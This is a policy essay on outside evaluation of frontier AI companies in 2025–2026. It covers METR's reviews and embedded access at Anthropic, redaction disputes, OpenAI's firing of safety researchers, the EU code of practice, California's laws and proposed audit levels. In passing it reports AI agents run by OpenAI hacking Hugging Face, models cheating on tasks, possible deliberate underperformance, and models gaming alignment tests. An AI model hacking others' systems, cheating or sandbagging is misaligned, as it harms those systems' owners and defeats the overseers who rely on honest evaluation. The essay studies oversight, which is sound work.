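METR also had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. After the pilot, it acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. A company can do that simply by withholding a result, as Arconic did when it sent the BBA the riveted panel's fire test but not the cassette's. METR's checklist of assurances helps a little, because a company that signs a false statement is in a worse position than one that stayed silent, and the question about whistleblowers gives employees some leverage. However, Anthropic's answers to the pilot checklist remained private, so outsiders cannot compare them with what emerges later.

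Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer. METR does this work unpaid, as its *Featured Research* confirms, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to do a review like this one. Anthropic's policy also does not firmly require a review. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, points out that the version adopted in February 2026 says the company will "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review.

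Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could itself ask for an external review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report and thinks it should next time. A reviewer chosen by the Trust would depend less on the goodwill of the people whose work it judges. The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), contains one other review, listed in its contents as "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude is Anthropic's own model, so that review is hardly independent.

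METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence and, in November, doubted its claim about a threshold, which is some evidence that the relationship has not made METR timid. But METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model in use poses a high risk, so Anthropic's restraint in using its veto and redactions has been tested only by reviews whose main conclusion it liked.

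## Evaluators inside AI companies and the dispute over what they may publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. Such embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but have access close to that of the company's own staff. They can look for evidence themselves, instead of depending mostly on the company to supply it, as reviewers of a risk report do.

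An embedded evaluator learns trade secrets, so AI companies want some control over what evaluators publish. A right of approval lets a company block a report entirely. A right of redaction lets it remove particular facts, but it must allow the rest to be published. A company with only a right to comment can ask for changes, but the evaluator can refuse.

### What companies could control before the pledges

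METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report. In return, OpenAI completed a checklist of assurances, and its answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also used AI to read through GPT-5's reasoning. This caught many cases of cheating, and METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But because OpenAI had to approve the report, readers couldn't be sure they were seeing all of METR's objections.

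METR got better terms for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and examine non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could approve which non-public evidence METR made public. The companies had no editorial control over the rest of METR's public report, including its conclusions.

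METR's next big investigation was of an actual incident in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine its internal records of the attack. Reuters reports that the investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stayed only two days, they would have worked from the incomplete set.

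OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they added that their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report had been influenced by a worry that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outside evaluators after future incidents.

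A better contract wouldn't remove that worry, because a developer with no control over the report's text can still decline to invite the evaluator back. METR and Redwood disclosed the worry, so readers can at least take it into account.

### The September pledges and the October negotiations

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He wrote that the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet worked out what Faculty could see or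 how it would report.

OpenAI also said, as principles, that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information. It said assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their own findings. Neither company's pledge settled who decides what is sensitive.

That question dominated the talks that followed. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators who had worked inside one company would take its proprietary information to rivals. According to one of these people, the precautions under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators' work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another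 at the same time.

Both precautions would have drawbacks. Employees are less likely to tell an evaluator something awkward in front of a colleague than in private. And if the ban applied to whole organisations rather than individuals, an evaluator such as METR, whose May report covered four companies, could no longer compare several from the inside.

Evaluators have their own protections against leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to visible only to some of its own staff. This information includes details of its access to unreleased models and its dealings with AI companies. The policy mainly guards against leaks through conversation and computer systems and also limits how much any one employee could give away, but a company still has to trust METR to follow it.

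Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of Reuters' account. Anthropic said that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before, in current talks, that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. It said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

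These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic described its current talks, and one of Reuters' sources agreed that the company's position had changed by 8 October. Anthropic also confirmed that it wanted an approval right over newcomers. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but the dispute is partly about how much a company can remove from a report it cannot block. Reuters saw one contract, of a kind AI companies and evaluators already use, that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, that clause can give it much of the power of an approval right.

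However, the sources were anonymous and neither company has published its drafts, so outsiders can't tell how hard either company pushed or what its staff thought they were asking for.

Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Protection from retaliation may be the hardest condition to secure. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anybody says so. The White House accord of late September included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work, so each evaluator has had to bargain separately.

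### Anthropic's three tiers

METR published its own proposals on 14 October, calling for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced a three-tier system, which Reuters described in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Tier | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can publish | Evaluator |
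|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions that it can publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

Six METR researchers can use systems roughly equivalent to those available to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't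 reveal what Anthropic removed.

News reports disagree about the restrictions on customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of the network). Reuters describes all three as off limits to METR. UA.News and an earlier story about the same announcement, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describe them as grounds for redaction.

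The difference matters because METR can tell the public whether a redaction affects its conclusions only if it has read the redacted passage. Customer data may rarely affect a judgement about risk, but legal advice about a serious incident could, and so could a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out in readable text.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the weakest publication rights. Careless disclosure could do the most harm on this subject, so some control is reasonable. But a right to redact would let Anthropic remove dangerous details. Its right to approve publication adds only the power to block the rest, including an unfavourable verdict.

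Anthropic gives a different reason for approving reports from new evaluators, saying that the evaluators are still learning how its models operate and establishing a working relationship. New reviewers will make mistakes, but Anthropic could point these out in comments. It has also said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. SecureBio therefore has to criticise Anthropic's report while Anthropic is deciding whether to expand SecureBio's access and rights. Anthropic may not intend to punish criticism, but the arrangement would look better if it had set the conditions for that decision in advance.

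Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects METR's six people to use most of their capacity to keep up with internal documents, and wants their number to grow as Anthropic's models become more capable. The comparison also fails because a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot ask them to leave.

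Six people can still investigate one question thoroughly. METR was already close to finishing such an investigation at Anthropic, under an older agreement.

### How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. Anthropic supplied data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, the same day as its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report.

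This study was separate from the embedding programme and began before it, but it is still the best available test of how much an evaluator with deep access can publish when its evidence is commercially valuable.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. One of METR's main sources was Anthropic's index, which combines benchmark scores into a single scale. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

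METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. If AIaccounted for 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of 2 times.

Including unreleased models changed the estimate of acceleration. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a public model, had put it at 1.7. METR's higher figure includes models that Anthropic had not released, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three whose training finished between July and October. Their scores make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at the public models could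 argue this. Anthropic let METR use the unreleased models' scores under codenames, so the public gained evidence that it could not have got from any system card.

METR also reported informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. A 12-fold speedup for individuals is compatible with a much smaller one for the company, because AI may speed up only part of the work. If people were 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the rest, the company would work about 1.8 times as fast overall. Because METR published both the polls and its reasons for discounting them, readers can judge whether it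 was right to do so.

METR acknowledged that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The period from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks.

### What Anthropic removed

For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

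According to thezvi, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of whether limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop Anthropic from making further progress. METR saw no evidence of an important obstacle in the next 12 months, but said that its understanding had changed several times during the study and that it was not confident in the conclusion. A government planning for the next year would probably care more about this forecast than about the 1.9 figure, but it has only METR's conclusion and caveats, without the analysis behind them.

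Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. When evidence is ambiguous, small differences in judgement add up. Suppose two people start with even odds on a claim and see three independent pieces of evidence. One thinks each piece doubles the odds, and the other thinks each is neutral. The first ends up 89% confident and the second stays at 50%, though neither has made an obvious mistake. A reader who sees only the first person's conclusion can't know that the second was possible.

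METR accepted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that the report falls short of evidence transparency.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, conceded in a post reprinted by ETV Bharat that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, writing that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would disclose commercially sensitive information and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

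Nothing published so far suggests that Anthropic used the redactions to avoid embarrassment. The company let METR report that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, weeks after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down and in the same month as its planned stock market listing. It also left in METR's conclusion, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that the company's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", which a company trying to censor METR would have removed first. METR says it described every redaction important to its conclusions, either in its table or elsewhere in the text.

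The terms announced on 15 October look narrower. If Anthropic can redact only customer data, privileged material and certain details of architecture, it could hardly remove most of the key evidence from a study like this one, unless the causes of the speed-up are architectural. But according to news reports, the permitted categories "include" these three, so there may be others. It will become clear how narrow the categories are when METR's embedded team publishes something Anthropic would prefer to keep from its competitors.

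### Evidence transparency against secrecy

Six weeks before METR's study came out, METR employee Ajeya Cotra published a personal essay on why such evidence should be public, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra thinks most safety claims are too vague to be true or false, even though politicians and companies talk about evaluators "verifying" them. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, its training may simply have taught it to game them.

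In her view, evaluators should therefore spend less effort on checking claims and more on producing evidence. They should form hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could read the evidence and form their own view on difficult questions instead of relying on the evaluators' judgement.

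Cotra expects this to help the companies learn from each other. She often talks to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' system cards and risk reports to see how others monitor their models or train them to be aligned. But these documents seldom contain enough detail for the researchers to copy the methods. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share such details privately, and attempts to arrange this have run into difficulty.

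Scientists outside the companies would also benefit. They now know too little to participate fully in debates about safety standards. They also have different incentives, because a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they gain much less than company employees do from faster progress. Cotra thinks standards written with their help would balance safety and speed differently.

Her last argument is that outsiders can tell whether an evaluator investigated well only if it publishes its evidence and methods along with its verdict. Requiring this would show which evaluators are competent and reduce what a company gains by choosing a friendly one. The history of the Grenfell cladding supports her. Designers saw the certificate for Kingspan's K15 but not the thin file behind it, so they could not tell how little the certifiers had checked.

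The usual reply is that companies need to protect trade secrets. They have spent heavily on their methods and may stop admitting evaluators if each report reveals some of them. The warning is partly a threat, but evaluators take it seriously, as METR and Redwood did over the Hugging Face report. Preventing misuse is a simpler reason to withhold details, since a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards helps attackers whatever the author intended. That risk justifies removing instructions from a report, but rarely its conclusions.

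In his argument about faster rivals, McCandlish claims that secrecy protects the public as well as Anthropic, because openness about the causes of the speed-up would lead to dangerous systems sooner. That concern is reasonable for methods of speeding up research, but it applies much less to the information that Cotra most wants companies to share, since learning how Anthropic monitors its agents does not teach a rival to train better models.

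The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. To judge whether Anthropic's progress will keep accelerating, an outsider needs to know what is causing it, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. A rule that separates "safety information" from "capabilities information" will not resolve such a case.

McCandlish's argument is also hard for outsiders to test. They don't know what the methods are, whether rivals already use them, or how much time publication would save those rivals. The company making the argument benefits if people accept it. This doesn't make it wrong, but it is a good reason to let someone who has read the redacted passages say whether the stated reason is plausible, as the third tier allows METR to do.

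Cotra does not expect perfect openness, because evaluators have limited time and have to negotiate redactions. In the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood described their methods but did not publish their prompts or code. Still, she thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. A reader of the study of Anthropic could not interpret its findings that well. That study examined how Anthropic makes progress, while the Hugging Face report covered what a company's agents had done to somebody else's systems, which a company can disclose without explaining how it builds its models. Evaluators can probably come closer to Cotra's standard when they investigate incidents than when they forecast how fast a company's research will go.

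### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 8 October 2026, during the negotiations over publication rights, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, made their case in public. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR and Redwood.

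Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, with no details and nothing in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he added (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

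OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and later called it a "significant breach of trust".

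The two sides agree that contact with an outside safety organisation was at issue. They disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules during that contact, whether they did something else, and whether any of this was the real reason for the dismissals. An outsider can't settle these questions. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details of a personnel matter, but those reasons don't explain why it would withhold them from the people concerned, as Korbak says it did. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns.

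Thezvi reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their reaction is better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened. The researchers may have said nothing about any further breach because there was none, because they didn't know what OpenAI meant, or because they preferred not to mention it.

The dismissals may discourage other employees whichever account is correct. An engineer who sees that OpenAI's main contact with METR was dismissed over that contact, and who doesn't know what he did wrong, will find it safest to say very little. Evaluators would then miss information they couldn't get by requesting documents. METR and Redwood had just learned, in a case involving Hugging Face, how incomplete a first batch of records can be.

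In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its safety staff and external ones. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in third-party evaluators.

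Anthropic announced its three tiers a week later and said it was in talks with other evaluators, including Hugging Face. As a rough rule, Anthropic's staff can now tell METR whatever they would tell a colleague working on alignment. The rule will help them most if Anthropic also puts in writing what happens to an employee who follows it but, in the company's opinion, says too much.

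## What laws and voluntary agreements now require

Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model publicly available in late March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. No law in the European Union or the United States yet required developers to publish such a report.

Lawmakers have since filled part of that gap. Most of the new rules require developers to disclose information, but few require them to let an outsider check the evaluation first.

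### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

Google had promised better safety reporting. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) traces the promise to a White House meeting in July 2023, where Google and other companies agreed to publish a report with every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google made similar pledges under a G7 code that October and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul it also agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models' risks, if they do at all.

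Google gave several explanations for the missing model card. On 2 April it told *Fortune* that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental", according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google also called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025).

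This makes some sense, since a preview may change before the final version, and one thorough report per family takes less work than a report on every variant. But people face a model's risks as soon as they can use it, whatever the company calls the release, and by mid-April Google was offering this one to American college students. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought Google either had not finished its safety testing or was holding back the results until the full release, and outsiders could not tell which.

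They also could not tell who else had tested the model. In April, Google did not answer when *Fortune* asked whether the British or American government institutes had done so. It replied only after 60 British lawmakers accused it in August of breaking its Seoul pledge, saying that the UK's AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say how long each had to test.

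OpenAI gave a different reason that spring for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", although it advertised the model as more capable than GPT-4o, which had a report. A company that makes a voluntary pledge also decides what counts as a release and which models are frontier.

### The EU's code of practice

The most detailed rules are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a tool for meeting such obligations. The code is voluntary, so a developer can refuse to sign it and try to satisfy the regulator, the EU's AI Office, in some other way. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining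 developers of these models in August 2026.

Before a developer that signs puts a new model on the market, it must have qualified outside evaluators test the model for serious risks, in addition to its own staff. It chooses the evaluators but must justify the choice by their expertise and security. An "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach its own conclusions. Whether one large contract amounts to financial dependence is open to argument.

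Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, which may include its internal workings, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant information about the training data and earlier test results. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission.

Under one of the code's two exceptions, a developer can do without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

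The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. It must also pose no materially different kind of risk and have no known feature that would make it materially more dangerous. A company's new flagship will rarely qualify because companies build flagships to score higher, but a smaller or cheaper model might.

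Any model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore skip outside evaluation of a new model by comparing it with an older one that outsiders never tested either.

The developer sends its full report to the AI Office, which may see everything except what national security law protects. The report has to include much of what the system cards of 2025 left out. The developer has to describe the conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It also has to attach any available reports from those evaluators.

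For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. If a problem occurs in a tenth of the runs, five samples will include at least one bad run with probability $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of attempts, and at that rate five samples would reveal the cheating only about 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but its staff would first have to suspect that more are needed.

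The public gets much less, because developers publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing serious risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they do not have to publish the evaluators' reports. Evaluators can decide whether to publish their own findings, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements. The negotiations at Anthropic and OpenAI showed that those limits may be strict.

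Developers also promise that, once a model is released, they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find, and they normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The code would only partly have prevented the Gemini episode. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can deliver its report up to 15 business days late, or three weeks, which is as long as Google took to publish its model card. But the developer must send the AI Office an interim report with its reasons for going ahead, so the regulator would have had Google's reasons while the public waited for the card.

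The code is also weaker for models that a company uses only internally. The developer must complete the full assessment before a model goes on the market, but until then lighter, automated tests are enough. METR's review at Anthropic examined the danger that a model could speed up AI research, and such a model could do much of that work before any customer uses it.

### California's disclosure law and its new register of auditors

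California takes nearly the opposite approach: the public gets the report, but no outside party has to check it. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*.

The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. By the time such a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, refers to third-party evaluators, "if any", so a developer that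 used none can comply by disclosing that. An ordinary system card can fulfil the duty, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

If SB 53 had applied in March 2025, Google would have had to publish some information about Gemini 2.5 Pro's risks at release, unless it could persuade California that an "experimental" release was not a deployment. It would also have had to disclose the role of outside testers, which it actually took five months to do.

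The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Legislators delayed the start of the audits to 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, then left them out of the final law. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without outside verification the state may catch only fairly egregious violations. It quotes an expert report commissioned by California, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient".

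On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that prepare for audits without requiring them. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will decide which bodies qualify as "independent verification organisations" and regulate them. An Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill defined their audits as checks that an AI system complies with state law, or assessments against an "advanced safety standard" (California State Assembly). Under AB 1405, the state will keep a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (CIO Dive). A news article on the California State Senate's website describes the two laws as the infrastructure for a voluntary system of third-party review.

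The laws address a real complaint. At a workshop in October 2024, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there was no clear framework for telling which third-party evaluators were trustworthy, and in which fields (Freedom to Tinker). Buyers, insurers and journalists could use a state register to check whether an auditor has met some minimum standard. But developers will still decide whether to commission an audit and which registered auditor to hire. Accreditation can also miss problems. Before the Grenfell fire, Britain's accreditation service missed failings at the bodies that certified building products.

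### Other American measures

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also mainly a disclosure law. Illinois's SB 315 is stricter and requires annual audits from 2028. An annual audit can examine how a company makes its safety decisions, but a model released the day after one audit could be in use for a year before the next. The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal in Congress.

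On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. Their promises included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR reported that the accord signalled that there would be no government regulation for now. The signatories did not settle who would choose the auditor, whether the audit would come before a release, what the auditor would see or what anyone would publish.

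Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. A company could give an evaluator just as little time and still keep its promise under the accord.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Must outsiders review? | When |
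|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Before release |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Report due by release |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No | When a developer wants an audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No review required |
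| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Yes | Every year |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Promised only | Not specified |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Not law | Not law |

### What companies' own frameworks commit them to

California and the EU both rely on safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

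Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best practice on every criterion. If one company scored 80% on the first of two equally weighted criteria and 20% on the second, and another company did the opposite, both would average 50% but the peer ceiling would be 80%. The ceiling across all the criteria was 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by copying its competitors' best practices.

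The gap was largest in governance, where the median was 20% and the ceiling 75%. Independent oversight was especially weak. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, three others scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the remaining eight must have scored lower. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, meaning they had not committed even to a check by their own staff.

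The scores are based on documents, so a company with careful practices and a short policy would do badly. The researchers checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality. They took their benchmark from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was on the team, so another group might have weighted the criteria differently. A score of zero is harder to dismiss because it depends only on whether the company wrote anything relevant.

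The study's most useful finding for lawmakers is that companies' commitments were often vague. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to one million dollars for each violation of its own framework, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies the law covers. Even so, a lawyer would probably advise a company to avoid promises that it could be caught breaking. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework might find full compliance even if the framework required very little.

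### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors, proposes more demanding audits that would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with outside standards. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its security, internal use of models and decision-making, because a test of one model can miss a danger that comes from how the company uses it.

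The proposal sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues want this as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
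- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Readers can infer from an audit's level roughly what kind of failure the audit could miss. For instance, METR acknowledged that a developer could have gamed its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, so that review was far from AAL-4.

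Under the proposal, audit conclusions would also expire. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them no longer held, for example because the developer had changed the model. Companies would combine periodic deep audits with reviews after major releases or incidents, and with automated monitoring in between. The proposal would address a real problem, since Anthropic already had a stronger model when METR's review of Opus 4.6 came out in May 2026.

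Brundage and colleagues expect the public to read summaries or redacted reports, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full text. They think many details are legitimately secret and need expert interpretation anyway. Ajeya Cotra would presumably object that readers who see only a verdict cannot judge the auditor. Under the proposal, an "auditor of auditors" would do that for them. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. That might work well, but the public would have to trust two bodies whose evidence it could not see.

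Several of the co-authors work for evaluation organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the obstacles better than most people, but their employers might gain business from such a system.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

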